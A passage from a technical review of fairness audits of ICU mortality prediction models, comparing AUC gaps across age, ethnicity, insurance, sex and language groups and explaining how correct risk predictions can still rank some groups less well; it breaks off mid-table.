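The result describes how ethnicity affects the prediction for a patient with no other data, which never happens. The formula also divides zero by zero if a yes-or-no flag is coded as zero. This might be how the depression flag, which is never set, got into AutoInt's top 50.

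A model's use of the ethnicity field may also be innocent, since the value "Unknown" is associated with a doubled risk of death. Importance scores do not distinguish this from assigning different risks to Black and White patients with the same condition.

Meng and colleagues also expected more important attributes to have a lower minimum AUC (the AUC of the worst-ranked group), and they found this trend in every model they examined. Age was the most important attribute and had the most obvious gap, while ethnicity and gender were the least important and had high minimum AUCs. But each trend rests on five points, one per attribute, and appeared only with DeepLift and a close variant. They report no obvious connection for the other importance methods, or for the macro-average and smallest-group AUC. DeepLift was also one of the weaker methods in the ROAR test. For the TCN, it gave an average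 AUC of 0.898, hardly different from 0.901 for random removal.

Two simpler experiments would better show whether the models use ethnicity unfairly. One is to retrain each model without the ethnicity field and compare the group AUCs. The other is to change only the recorded ethnicity of each test patient and measure how much the predicted risk changes. Neither would detect a model that infers ethnicity from other inputs, but both would test the field itself under realistic conditions. The preprint raised the question of whether models should use demographic features at all, and noted that leaving out age would reduce accuracy. Its abstract called all the predictors "generally fair". The journal abstract replaces that phrase with the warning about racial attributes, although the AUCs are identical in both versions.

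### Later comparisons of architectures

The LSTM and the transformer provide the most direct evidence on whether architecture matters when overall accuracy is equal. Both have an overall AUC of 0.941 and the same macro-average, and their minimum AUCs are 0.896 and 0.898. Their AUCs differ by 0.021 in the smallest group, but one patient's death could account for that difference. These two very different designs therefore performed about equally well on the worst-ranked group, though this is only one pair of models on one split.

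Newer studies help explain why architecture might matter so little. In *SLICES*, Ill, Proios and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of model on a single pipeline with MIMIC-IV and eICU, training each with five different seeds and patient splits. The models included a transformer trained from scratch; GRU-D, a recurrent network related to the LSTM that accounts for which measurements are missing; and XGBoost, a collection of decision trees that uses summary statistics. They also pretrained transformers on unlabelled records, for example by having them reconstruct hidden hours, before training them to predict deaths.

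For predicting death in hospital on MIMIC-IV, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.565 for the plain transformer, 0.577 for both GRU-D and XGBoost, and 0.579 for the best pretrained transformer. In Meng and colleagues' study, it ranged from 0.508 to 0.769. The two studies used different sets of patients, so the spread within each is informative but the levels are not comparable. XGBoost scored about as well as the sequence models using only summaries, including each variable's first and last values and how often staff measured it. AutoInt did not have those summaries, so its low scores may be due more to the summaries it received, or to its training, than to the loss of the hourly grid.

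The training procedure made a larger difference than the architecture in *SLICES*. The best pretrained transformer had a precision-recall area of 0.520 when Ill and colleagues froze it and trained only a simple final layer, and 0.579 when they fine-tuned the whole network. That difference of 0.059 is about four times the spread between the supervised models and the fully fine-tuned pretrained ones. The order of the models also changed with the outcome: GRU-D was clearly ahead of XGBoost at predicting death in the next 24 hours (0.480 against 0.402), but they tied on death at any time before discharge.

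*One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the comparison to Mamba, a state-space model. Like an LSTM, a state-space model carries a running summary forward through time, but its update rule lets it process long records efficiently. The paper pretrained Mamba and transformer models on health records with several training objectives and tested them at a large urban medical centre. With the same objective, called ORA, the transformer had an AUC of 0.968 for mortality and Mamba had 0.946. Switching the transformer to the objective from an earlier model, SurvivEHR, made a larger difference, lowering its AUC to 0.923. With ORA, Mamba was better than the transformer at predicting heart attacks, strokes and a liver disease. These overall AUCs show that architecture and training can change accuracy, but they don't measure accuracy within patient groups.

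Tan and colleagues come closer to the design needed to answer the question. They trained a logistic regression, a tree-based model and an LSTM on the same features, used five-fold validation, and computed AUCs by ethnicity. However, they wanted to learn how adding training data affects each group, and did not aim to match the models on overall accuracy.

Group gaps can also change while the model stays the same. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) asked a language model to predict deaths in intensive care. With the basic prompt, the largest AUC gap was 0.07, between age groups. Adding examples of past cases to the prompt reduced the largest gap to 0.03, with an overall AUC of about 0.88. An auditor could have reached different conclusions about whether this language model was fairer than an LSTM, depending on the prompt.

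A convincing test of whether architecture affects group AUCs would compare only training runs with nearly equal overall AUCs. It should start with the age bands, which have enough deaths to reveal an AUC difference of a few hundredths. The LSTM and the transformer on MIMIC-IV would be a sensible first pair, since their overall AUCs match.

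## Whether the same gaps appear in other hospitals and models

In four other audits of mortality predictions, AUC is lower for older patients than for younger ones, as it was in the MIMIC-IV study by Meng and colleagues. Gaps by ethnicity and insurance are much less consistent. AUC is lower for Black patients than for White patients in some datasets and higher in others, and a gap between patients with Medicaid and those with private insurance appears in only some of the results within a single study. Most of these audits use records from the same Boston hospital, so where they agree, they are better evidence that a gap recurs across models than that it recurs across hospitals.

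### What each study tested

Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022), in *Peeking into a black box*, audited an LSTM that Harutyunyan and colleagues built on MIMIC-III and that dozens of research teams had used as a benchmark. The model takes no protected attribute as an input. They also ran it on 6,407 ICU stays at Stanford between 2014 and 2019. Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, tested a different network on a similar set of MIMIC-III patients, with the notes that staff write at admission as an additional input.

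*Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* (Sarkar, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested conventional severity scores. It tested APACHE IVa, an update of APACHE IV, on 122,919 eICU stays and the Oxford Acute Severity of Illness Score (OASIS), which needs only ten variables, on 43,823 MIMIC-III stays. It also tested SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which sums scores of 0 to 4 for each of six organ systems, in both databases.

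Two audits from 2026 use MIMIC-IV. In *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, Ellen, Hao and colleagues applied a revised version of SOFA to 64,015 patients. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* evaluates a neural network on 9,806 test patients, using only data from the first six hours of the stay.

| Study | Data | Hours of input | Outcome | Model | Overall AUC |
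|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Röösli and colleagues | MIMIC-III, Stanford | 48 | Death in hospital | LSTM | 0.827 to 0.872 |
| Roller and colleagues | MIMIC-III | 48 | Death in hospital | Network with notes | 0.89 |
| Sarkar and colleagues | eICU | 24 | Death in hospital | APACHE IVa | 0.86 |
| Sarkar and colleagues | MIMIC-III | 24 | Death in hospital | OASIS | 0.76 |
| Ellen and colleagues | MIMIC-IV | 24 | Death in the ICU or within six hours of leaving it | SOFA-2 | 0.77 |
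| *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* | MIMIC-IV | 6 | Death in hospital within 30 days | Six-hour network | 0.897 |

The overall AUCs can't be used to rank the models, because the patients and outcomes differ too. Changing only the definition of death, from within 48 hours to within 30 days, lowered the six-hour network's AUC from 0.937 to 0.897. Its 30-day AUC fell further at other hospitals, to 0.833 in Bern and 0.727 in eICU, the latter partly because only 18% of its inputs could be rebuilt from the eICU records. The network was audited across patient groups only in Boston. It is therefore safest to compare groups within each study, then check whether the gaps go in the same direction across studies.

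The two MIMIC-III networks are not independent evidence either, because their test sets probably consist largely of the same people. In both studies 11.6% of the test patients died, and the death rates among White patients differ by less than 0.1 percentage points.

### One model in Boston and at Stanford

Röösli and colleagues first reproduced the benchmark in Boston, then tested the same trained model at Stanford, and finally retrained it on Stanford data. Only the hospital changes between the first two tests. Retraining changes the training data but also shrinks the test set, because most Stanford patients are then needed for training.

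| Trained on | Tested on | Overall AUC (95% interval) | Medicaid compared with private insurance | Black compared with White patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | MIMIC-III | 0.861 (0.842 to 0.879) | Lower AUC | Lower AUC |
| MIMIC-III | Stanford | 0.827 (0.810 to 0.843) | No clear difference | Lower AUC |
| Stanford | Stanford | 0.872 (0.839 to 0.904) | Lower AUC | Much lower AUC |

They plot the group AUCs and their intervals but don't give the numerical values. They call the gaps significant but report no test of the differences between groups.

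They attributed a gap to the model only if the two groups had similar death rates, or if the group with the lower AUC also had the lower death rate, because they expected a lower death rate to make prediction easier. In the first stage, 8.5% of Medicaid patients and 8.3% of privately insured patients died, so the insurance gap met this condition. So did the ethnicity gap, with death rates of 9.7% for Black patients and 11.3% for White patients. The condition makes sense for the precision-recall area, which they also examined and which depends directly on the death rate, but it is stricter than necessary for the AUC.

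A bigger problem is that few Medicaid patients died in two of the test sets. The published counts and death rates imply about 23 such deaths in the first set, 104 in the second and 20 in the third. The Medicaid gap appeared only in the two sets with few deaths, so it could be due to chance. It could also mean that something about Medicaid patients in Boston, or the way the hospital recorded their care, made them harder to rank there.

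The Black–White gap appears three times, but each time it is based on few deaths. There were probably fewer than 30 deaths among Black patients in the first test set and about 33 in the second. With 33 deaths and an AUC near 0.83, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.045. The width of the overall interval after retraining suggests a test set of about a fifth of the Stanford stays. That would include about five deaths among Black patients, so each death would determine a fifth of the group's AUC. Röösli and colleagues describe the gap as largest after retraining, when the evidence for it is weakest.

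### Age

The age gap is large in every study that compares young patients with old ones. *Responsible AI for Sepsis Prediction* (2026) adds results for a third set of age bands, from a tree-based model that predicts death in patients with sepsis. The table shows the youngest and oldest bands. The intervals for the last two differences are calculated from the published group intervals.

| Model | Youngest band | Oldest band | Difference |
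|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA-2 | 18–44: 0.85 (0.83 to 0.87) | 75 and over: 0.72 (0.70 to 0.73) | 0.14 (0.11 to 0.16) |
| Six-hour network | 18–49: 0.955 (0.942 to 0.968) | 80 and over: 0.853 (0.829 to 0.875) | 0.10 (0.08 to 0.13) |
| Sepsis model | 18–40: 0.935 (0.902 to 0.965) | Over 80: 0.826 (0.799 to 0.853) | 0.11 (0.07 to 0.15) |

The AUC also falls across the middle age bands. For SOFA-2, it is 0.80 at ages 45 to 64 and 0.75 at 65 to 74. For the six-hour network, it is 0.901 at 50 to 64 and 0.878 at 65 to 79. The sepsis model's AUC falls only slightly between ages 41 and 80, from 0.875 to 0.871, before the drop in the oldest band.

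The gap appears in all of these models, although they differ in design, inputs and outcome. SOFA-2 is a sum of points that does not include age, while age is the most important input to the six-hour network. One study counts deaths in the ICU, and another counts deaths in hospital over 30 days. The gap is therefore unlikely to come from a particular network design or from the way a model uses age.

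Roller and colleagues found a smaller difference, with an AUC of 0.86 for patients over 75 and 0.89 for all patients, including those over 75. Their appendix lists 24 deaths among the 834 test patients over 75, a death rate of 3%, compared with 17% for the same age group in the training data. The 24 is almost certainly a misprint, since the appendix lists the same number of deaths for Black patients.

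Evidence from other hospitals is limited. SOFA-2, the six-hour network and the network with notes were all audited in Boston, and neither Röösli and colleagues nor Sarkar and colleagues report AUCs by age. The best outside support comes from *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), which covers 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in the Toronto area, though these patients were on general medical wards and mostly not in intensive care. Performance at predicting death within 14 days varied by age but hardly differed between men and women. A simple next step would be to compute APACHE IVa's AUC by age in eICU, which has thousands of deaths from more than 200 hospitals.

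The Toronto study also supports Meng and colleagues' finding that models rank cancer patients less well. The AUC was 0.77 for patients with tumours, compared with 0.86 for those with circulatory diseases and 0.87 for those with infections.

### Ethnicity

The next table gives the AUCs by ethnicity, with 95% intervals where the studies report them. The intervals for APACHE IVa and OASIS come from the preprint by Sarkar and colleagues.

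| Data and model | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, APACHE IVa | 0.86 (0.860 to 0.868) | 0.87 (0.857 to 0.878) | 0.89 (0.874 to 0.903) | 0.86 (0.831 to 0.889) |
| eICU, SOFA | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| MIMIC-III, OASIS | 0.76 (0.75 to 0.77) | 0.75 (0.73 to 0.78) | 0.76 (0.72 to 0.81) | 0.77 (0.73 to 0.81) |
| MIMIC-III, SOFA | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| MIMIC-III, network with notes | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
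| MIMIC-IV, SOFA-2 | 0.77 (0.76 to 0.78) | 0.79 (0.77 to 0.82) | 0.76 (0.72 to 0.81) | 0.74 (0.69 to 0.78) |
| MIMIC-IV, six-hour network | 0.888 (0.877 to 0.900) | 0.906 (0.872 to 0.936) | 0.878 (0.808 to 0.937) | 0.881 (0.827 to 0.931) |

Black patients have a higher AUC than White patients in five of the seven rows, the opposite of what Röösli and colleagues found. The larger samples show no disadvantage for Black patients. They include 1,219 deaths in this group for the eICU figures, 443 for the MIMIC-III scores and 349 for SOFA-2. The network with notes has a lower AUC for Black patients, but its sample included 24 deaths in this group.

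Roller and colleagues report that their network performed significantly better for White than for Black patients, but they tested the area under the precision-recall curve, which was 0.62 for White and 0.45 for Black patients. A lower death rate reduces that area even when the model ranks patients equally well, and Black patients in their test set died less often (9% against 11%). The AUC gap is only 0.03, and with 24 deaths its standard error is about 0.05.

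The simplest explanation for the disagreement is chance in small samples. Another possibility is that neural networks trained mostly on White patients rank Black patients' risk less accurately, while simple scores do not. The six-hour network is evidence against this, since its AUC was slightly higher for Black patients, based on about 69 deaths in that group. The cohorts also differ, because the benchmark LSTM covers only patients who stayed at least 48 hours. Computing OASIS and SOFA on the LSTM's test patients would help identify the cause. If these scores also ranked Black patients' risk less accurately there, the cause would be the patient sample rather than the network.

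The differences between ethnic groups in APACHE IVa's AUC were statistically significant (p = 0.016), but only because the score ranked Hispanic patients particularly well. The interval for their AUC was the only one entirely above the interval for White patients. In MIMIC-III, the differences in OASIS's AUC were well within what chance would produce (p = 0.85). The AUC of 0.97 for Hispanic patients in the network with notes is based on eight deaths.

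The AUC gap between Asian and White patients depends on which severity score is used, even for the same patients and outcome. In eICU, the two groups have equal AUCs with APACHE IVa, but with SOFA the AUC is 0.05 lower for Asian patients. In MIMIC-IV, the AUC of SOFA-2 is also slightly lower for Asian patients, although the interval for the difference runs from 0.08 lower to 0.01 higher.

Results can also reverse between hospitals when the method stays the same. In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) trained a logistic regression at each of ten eICU hospitals and tested it at the others. They measured the share of deaths that the model missed, and compared Black, Hispanic and Asian patients as one group with everyone else. The typical difference was 9 percentage points. The model missed a larger share of deaths in the minority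 group for some pairs of hospitals and a smaller share for others. Some of this variation must be noise, since they used only 1,631 stays per hospital and one hospital had just 74 minority patients. When they pooled hospitals into four regions, the typical difference shrank to 4 points.

### Patients with no recorded ethnicity

The high death rate among patients with no recorded ethnicity, whom Meng and colleagues left out of their audit, also appears in the newer MIMIC-IV data. Ellen's team kept these 9,163 patients, 14% of the cohort, as a separate group. Of these, 14.1% died in the ICU, compared with 7.2% overall. SOFA-2's AUC for them was 0.74, slightly below the 0.77 for White patients.

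The six-hour network gives the opposite result for ranking. Its audit combines unknown and "other" ethnicities into one group, which had the highest AUC of any ethnic category, at 0.914 (0.898 to 0.929). Of these patients, 16.7% died. Merging a high-risk category with a lower-risk one may itself have raised the AUC. Both models still underestimated these patients' risk on average. Sarkar's team excluded everyone without a recorded ethnicity, so their study can't be used in this comparison.

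### Insurance, sex and language

SOFA-2 provides the best check on the Medicaid gap because 559 Medicaid patients died in that cohort. The AUC was 0.82 (0.80 to 0.84) for Medicaid patients and 0.81 (0.79 to 0.82) for privately insured patients. The data come from the same hospital where the benchmark LSTM had ranked Medicaid patients less accurately, but mostly from later years, and the model and outcome differ. This result and the one from the larger Stanford sample make it doubtful that AUC is generally lower for Medicaid patients.

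With SOFA-2, Medicare patients had the lowest AUC of the four insurance categories, at 0.73 (0.72 to 0.74), and Medicaid patients had the highest. Ellen and colleagues attribute the low Medicare AUC mainly to age. Meng and colleagues merged Medicare and Medicaid into one public group, so their analysis could not show a difference between the two.

AUC differs little between men and women in all of these models. Men had the higher AUC with the six-hour network (0.903 against 0.890), the sepsis model (0.877 against 0.864) and the network with notes (0.90 against 0.88). The intervals for men and women overlap in the first two. SOFA-2 had an AUC of 0.77 for both. The benchmark LSTM showed no notable difference at first, but women tended to have the higher AUC after the researchers retrained it at Stanford.

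Only the SOFA-2 study reports results by language. The AUC was 0.73 for patients whose main language was not English and 0.77 for English speakers, a difference of 0.04 (0.01 to 0.07). This is one of the better-supported gaps other than those between age groups, because the non-English group included 414 deaths. Ellen and colleagues suggest that language barriers may affect what staff record, or that care itself may differ. They did not adjust for age, so the gap could also arise if the non-English group was older.

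### Predicted risks that are too high or too low

Sarkar's team found a clearer pattern in the size of the predicted risks than in how the scores ranked patients. The table gives standardized mortality ratios, which fall below 1 when a score predicts more deaths than occurred.

| Data and score | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, APACHE IVa | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
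| MIMIC-III, OASIS | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.95 |

Both scores overestimated risk in every group, but more so for Black and Hispanic patients. APACHE IVa predicted 1,813 deaths among Black patients when 1,219 occurred. The difference between Black and White patients was significant with both scores, while the difference between Hispanic and White patients was significant only with OASIS.

*Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) found a gap in the same direction for SOFA in 111,885 eICU admissions. Among patients with fewer than 6 points, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of White patients. Part of the reason seems to be that SOFA's kidney points depend on creatinine, a waste product in the blood that is higher on average in Black patients than in White patients with the same kidney function. Some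 emergency plans would ration ICU beds by SOFA score, so a patient with an inflated score could be denied a bed. This study supports Sarkar's but is not a separate replication, because it uses the same database.

The six-hour network also overestimated risk for Black patients, by 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with 0.4 for White patients. The benchmark LSTM retrained at Stanford underestimated risk in every group, but least for Black patients, so their predictions were again high relative to the other groups. Their AUC was also lowest at that stage. SOFA-2 is the exception, because the single curve Ellen's team fitted to convert points into risks for all patients overestimated risk slightly more for White patients than for Black patients.

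Including age as an input seems to correct a model's average predicted risk for older patients without closing the gap in how well it ranks patients by risk. SOFA-2 does not include age, and its fitted risks were too low for patients aged 75 and over and too high for those under 45. The benchmark LSTM has no age input either, and it underestimated the risk of Medicare patients in both Boston and Stanford. The six-hour network does use age, and its average predictions were within half a percentage point of the observed death rate in all four age bands. Its AUC was still 0.10 lower in the oldest band than in the youngest.

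### Which gaps recur

| Gap | Found in | Absent or reversed in | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower AUC for older patients | Meng and colleagues' five models, SOFA-2, six-hour network, sepsis model, network with notes | None of the ICU audits that measured it | Recurs across models and outcomes, with little evidence from outside Boston |
| Lower AUC for Black than White patients | Benchmark LSTM in all three stages, network with notes | APACHE IVa and SOFA in eICU, SOFA in MIMIC-III, SOFA-2, six-hour network | Changes sign, and the larger samples show no disadvantage |
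| Higher AUC for Hispanic than White patients | APACHE IVa in eICU, benchmark LSTM in Boston, network with notes | OASIS, SOFA-2, six-hour network | Well supported only in eICU |
| Lower AUC for Asian than White patients | SOFA in eICU, possibly SOFA-2 | APACHE IVa on the eICU patients, OASIS | Depends on the score |
| Lower AUC for patients with no recorded ethnicity | SOFA-2 | Six-hour network, which groups them with "other" | Changes sign, although their high death rate recurs |
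| Lower AUC for Medicaid than private insurance | Benchmark LSTM in Boston and after retraining at Stanford | Benchmark LSTM moved to Stanford, SOFA-2 | Vanishes in the larger samples |
| Lower AUC for women than men | Six-hour network, sepsis model, network with notes, by 0.01 to 0.02 | SOFA-2, benchmark LSTM | Small or absent |
| Lower AUC for non-English speakers | SOFA-2 | No other audit measured it | Needs a second dataset |
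| Risk overestimated more for Black than White patients | APACHE IVa, OASIS, SOFA in eICU, six-hour network | SOFA-2 | Recurs in most datasets |

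## Why a correct model can rank one group less well

A model can give every patient the right probability of death and still have a lower AUC in one group than in another. This happens when patients who die and patients who survive have more similar risks in one group, which makes them harder to rank. A low group AUC therefore doesn't prove that the model is faulty or unfair, but it doesn't rule out a problem either, because poor records and unequal care can also make patients' risks look alike. Several tests can narrow down the cause, but each relies on assumptions that an auditor has to check.

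### Death rates and group AUCs

Meng and colleagues found that groups with higher death rates had lower AUCs (correlation −0.922, p < 0.00001). This might suggest that models generally rank patients badly when death rates are high.

However, the groups overlap, so the points are not independent and the p-value is too small. Apart from the age bands, the groups with the highest death rates are patients with public insurance (8.9%) and divorced or widowed patients (8.5%), and many of these are probably the same older people. If the models rank older patients less well for any reason, all of these groups will tend to have high death rates and low AUCs, so age alone could produce much of the correlation.

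The paper also doesn't specify how many points went into the correlation. It discusses the result alongside a figure covering both the full cohort and the cancer patients. About 16% of the cancer patients died, more than twice the rate in the full cohort, and all five models had lower AUCs for them. If the calculation pooled both sets, the difference between them would produce a strong negative correlation by itself.

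The Asian group, apparently the smallest in the study, does not fit the trend. Its death rate was above average, but its AUC was about the same as the AUC for all patients. The group had so few deaths in the test set that this is only weak evidence against the trend.

Evidence from other datasets is mixed. *Machine learning prediction of survival in centenarians after age 100* tested a model of one-year mortality on 174,606 people aged 85 to 105, most of them not in intensive care. From the youngest age band to the oldest, mortality rose from 7.9% to 27.8% and the AUC fell from 0.745 to 0.673. The bands don't overlap, so double counting cannot explain the trend. Taniguchi and Siqueira (2019), in an abstract for the *Tenth International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine for Latin America*, found that the SAPS 3 severity score ranked patients in a Brazilian ICU more accurately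 among those under 80 than among those over 80, which adds some evidence for the age gap from outside Boston.

*Predicting mortality in critically ill patients* reports an age gap in the opposite direction from the audits compared above. The AUC was 0.82 for patients under 50, 0.85 for those aged 50 to 65 and 0.88 for those over 65. The published intervals imply that the difference between the youngest and oldest groups is between about zero and 0.12, so it may be small.

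The age gap also depends on the outcome being predicted. When Adisa predicted hospital readmission with MIMIC-IV, the AUC was between 0.685 and 0.693 in all four age bands from 18 to 85. Those records come from the same hospital as most of the evidence for an age gap in mortality prediction.

### Correct probabilities with unequal AUCs

In the following two invented groups, the model gives every patient the correct probability of death, yet its AUC differs between the groups.

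| Group | True risks | Death rate | Average risk of those who died | Average risk of survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 90% of patients have a 1% risk, 10% have a 40% risk | 4.9% | 33% | 3% | 0.88 |
| Old | Half have a 10% risk, half have a 25% risk | 17.5% | 21% | 17% | 0.63 |

Among 1,000 old patients, 125 of the 500 at higher risk die and 375 survive, while 50 of the 500 at lower risk die and 450 survive. The 175 deaths and 825 survivors make 144,375 pairs. The model orders 125 × 450 = 56,250 of these pairs correctly and ties on 69,375, each of which counts as half a correct pair. The AUC is (56,250 + 34,687.5) / 144,375 = 0.63.

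The gap of 0.25 is real, and a doctor would find the ranking much less useful for old patients. But no better use of the same information would remove the gap, because ranking patients by their true risks gives the highest AUC that the information allows. A developer could close the gap only by making the model worse for the young or by collecting new information about the old. Suppose a new blood test split the old patients at 25% risk into equal halves with risks of 5% and 45%. The same patients would die, but the AUC for the old would rise from 0.63 to 0.76.

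A high death rate does not necessarily lower the AUC. In a hypothetical third group, 75% of patients have a 3% risk of death and 25% have a 61% risk. This group's death rate is 17.5%, the same as for the old, but its AUC is 0.88, the same as for the young. Randomly removing half of the survivors from any group nearly doubles its death rate but does not change its expected AUC.

When the probabilities are correct, the AUC follows exactly from the risks:

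AUC = ½ + d / [4 × m × (1 − m)]

Here m is the group's death rate and d is the average difference in risk between two randomly chosen patients. The value of d is almost the same for young patients (7.0 percentage points) and old patients (7.5 points). But m × (1 − m) is three times as large for old patients, so a similar difference in risk gives a much lower AUC. This is why AUCs often fall as death rates rise from low levels. They don't always fall, because differences in risk can grow along with the death rate, as they do in the third group.

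*The most commonly used disease severity scores are inappropriate for risk stratification* reports AUCs between 0.56 and 0.64 for several severity scores in older emergency department patients with sepsis. After the researchers excluded patients with acute organ dysfunction, the AUCs fell to between 0.43 and 0.59. The remaining patients presumably had more similar risks, which made them harder to rank.

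*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes the general problem, which economists and statisticians call infra-marginality. Error rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group, so a difference in error rates can come from discrimination or from different risk distributions. The same is true of the AUC. Meng and colleagues cite this argument but compare only death rates, which give the average of each group's risk distribution but not its spread.

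### Four ways in which groups can differ

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), Pfohl, Harris and colleagues argue that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness. They consider the best possible model, which outputs the true probability of the outcome given its inputs. Even with unlimited representative data, this model generally performs differently across groups if the groups themselves differ. Auditors who treat every gap as a fault will therefore sometimes criticize a model that could not be improved.

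They describe four simple kinds of difference. The last column applies their framework to the AUC in mortality prediction.

| Difference | What varies between groups | What stays the same | Effect on the best model's group AUCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of measurements, for example when one group has more patients with failing kidneys | The risk of death for patients with the same measurements | Can differ, because the risk spread can differ |
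| Outcome shift | The risk of death for patients with the same measurements, because of something unrecorded | The mix of measurements | Can differ |
| Label shift | The death rate | What the measurements of dying patients look like, and likewise for survivors | Equal |
| Presentation shift | What the measurements of dying patients or survivors look like | The death rate | Can differ |

Under label shift, the death rate changes without affecting the AUC. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the outcome occurred in 50% of one group and 10% of the other. In both groups, a single measurement averaged 1 among people with the outcome and −1 among the rest, with a standard deviation of 1. These settings imply an AUC of 0.92 in both groups. To simulate presentation shift, they kept the outcome rate at 50% in both groups but moved the two averages closer together in one group. The best model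 that uses group membership then has an AUC of 0.76 in that group and 0.92 in the other.

Under covariate shift, patients with the same measurements have the same risk whichever group they belong to, so adding group membership to the inputs cannot improve the best model. In the other three cases, leaving out group membership generally makes the predicted risks wrong for at least one group.

Differences between real patient groups rarely fit just one kind of shift. In the sepsis study, 91 patients triaged as non-urgent later needed admission with intravenous antibiotics. Of these, 45% of the 29 older patients died in hospital, compared with 8% of the younger ones. This looks like outcome shift, since older and younger patients in the same triage category had very different risks. It could also be presentation shift, if severe infection looks milder in older people.

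Pfohl and colleagues also tested their ideas on Californian census records, comparing six racial and ethnic groups. They predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 and whether someone with a low income had public health insurance. The share earning more than $50,000 ranged from 20% of Hispanic people to 50% of White people.

When the task was to predict income, differences in the recorded characteristics explained much of the variation in performance, and adding race and ethnicity to the inputs helped only a little. This is roughly what covariate shift would produce. When the task was to predict public insurance coverage, the recorded characteristics generally did not explain the differences, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. Something unrecorded probably affected coverage differently across groups. The explanation for a gap can therefore depend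 on the outcome being predicted, even with similar data from the same state. Because none of these records are medical, the experiments cannot explain the gaps in MIMIC-IV, but they do show how to investigate them.

Selection, meaning the rules and circumstances that determine who enters the data, is a further complication. Pfohl and colleagues show that if selection depends on both the outcome and either the measurements or group membership, a model that is optimal on the selected data can be wrong for the full population, by different amounts in different groups. Meng and colleagues exclude patients with less than 24 hours of records, many of whom died early. It is impossible to learn from the remaining patients whether those deaths would have been easy to predict, and in which groups.

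### What a best possible model can still get wrong

Pfohl and colleagues limit their conclusions to cases where accurate prediction serves every group and the data are representative and free of measurement bias. They warn against taking these assumptions for granted, and hospital records give good reasons to doubt them.

The "true" risk in their argument is the risk given what the hospital recorded. Suppose another group of young patients has the same underlying risks as the young in the example, but staff give only a random half of them the test that separates low from high risk. The best possible model gives everyone in the untested half the average risk of 4.9%, which is correct in that 4.9% of them die. But the group's AUC is 0.78 instead of 0.88. Unequal testing causes this gap, and a statistical check of the probabilities would show no error.

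The same records can also be less informative for one group than for another. In the sepsis study, all the scores ranked older patients less well than younger ones, but scores that included existing illnesses consistently did better than those based only on acute measurements such as blood pressure and breathing rate. A mortality model whose illness flags are mostly missing, as in Meng and colleagues' cohort, might therefore rank older patients especially poorly.

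Missing tests can distort the recorded outcome as well as the inputs. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) deals with diagnoses, where patients who were never tested for a disease can be recorded as not having it. Mortality has an advantage as an outcome because a death in hospital is much harder to overlook.

Unequal treatment can change who dies. The lower use of breathing support among Black patients in MIMIC-IV may be an example, though its cause is unknown. If some patients die because they received too little care, a model trained on their records will learn to predict those deaths. Its probabilities will be accurate, and its AUC may be high.

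Such a model could harm patients. A hospital that compares observed with predicted deaths would find a normal ratio for a group it treats badly, because the predictions already include the effects of the bad treatment. Doctors who take a high predicted risk as a sign that treatment is futile might withhold it, and the resulting deaths would appear to confirm the prediction.

### Treatment limits and end-of-life decisions

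Many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to limit or withdraw life support. Two patients with the same measurements can have different outcomes because one had asked not to be resuscitated, or because their families made different choices. Deaths are harder to predict when the model has no record of these decisions.

Even a small number of such decisions can lower a group's AUC. Suppose one in 20 of the young patients in the example has a treatment limit unrelated to the measurements, and 80% of the patients with a limit die. The group's death rate rises from 4.9% to 8.7%, and its AUC falls from 0.88 to 0.71. Groups in which such limits are common would therefore tend to have more deaths and lower AUCs, which is the pattern Meng and colleagues found. If the model also received the treatment limit as an input, the AUC would be 0.93, but part of the model's success would come from predicting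 the effects of a decision rather than those of an illness.

Treatment limits can also raise the AUC. If doctors and families withdraw support mainly from patients who already look the sickest, deaths will follow measured severity of illness more closely. Whether treatment limits raise or lower the AUC therefore depends on how closely these decisions follow measured severity.

In the sepsis study, excluding patients with a do-not-resuscitate order did not change how well the scores ranked patients, so recorded orders do not seem to explain the lower AUCs among older patients. But that study took place in emergency departments, and many decisions to withdraw life support come later, in the ICU. Meng and colleagues mention racial differences in end-of-life care but did not test whether these affected their results. One of the two works they cite on this point concerns immigrants in Ontario,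 not patients in MIMIC.

An auditor could exclude patients who had a treatment limit by the time of prediction and recompute each group's AUC. This assumes that staff recorded the limits equally well in every group. Limits set after the prediction are harder to handle, since excluding those patients would remove many of the deaths the model is supposed to predict.

### Comparing the observed AUC with the AUC that the predictions imply

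If a model's predicted risks are correct, they determine its expected AUC, called the model-based concordance. An auditor can compute it from the predicted risks alone. For each ordered pair of patients i and j, the chance that i dies and j survives is risk(i) × (1 − risk(j)). When these chances are added up over all pairs, the model-based concordance is the share of the total that comes from pairs in which i has the higher predicted risk, with ties counting half. The earlier formula gives the same result when predicted risks replace the true ones.

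In *Model-Based ROC Curve*, Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2021) show how to use the comparison to distinguish a narrower spread of risk from a badly fitting model. They applied a correct one-predictor model with an AUC of 0.740 to four populations. The value in the last row follows from the predicted risks being the same as in the second row.

| Spread of the predictor | Effect of the predictor on risk | Observed AUC | Model-based concordance |
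|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 0.740 | 0.740 |
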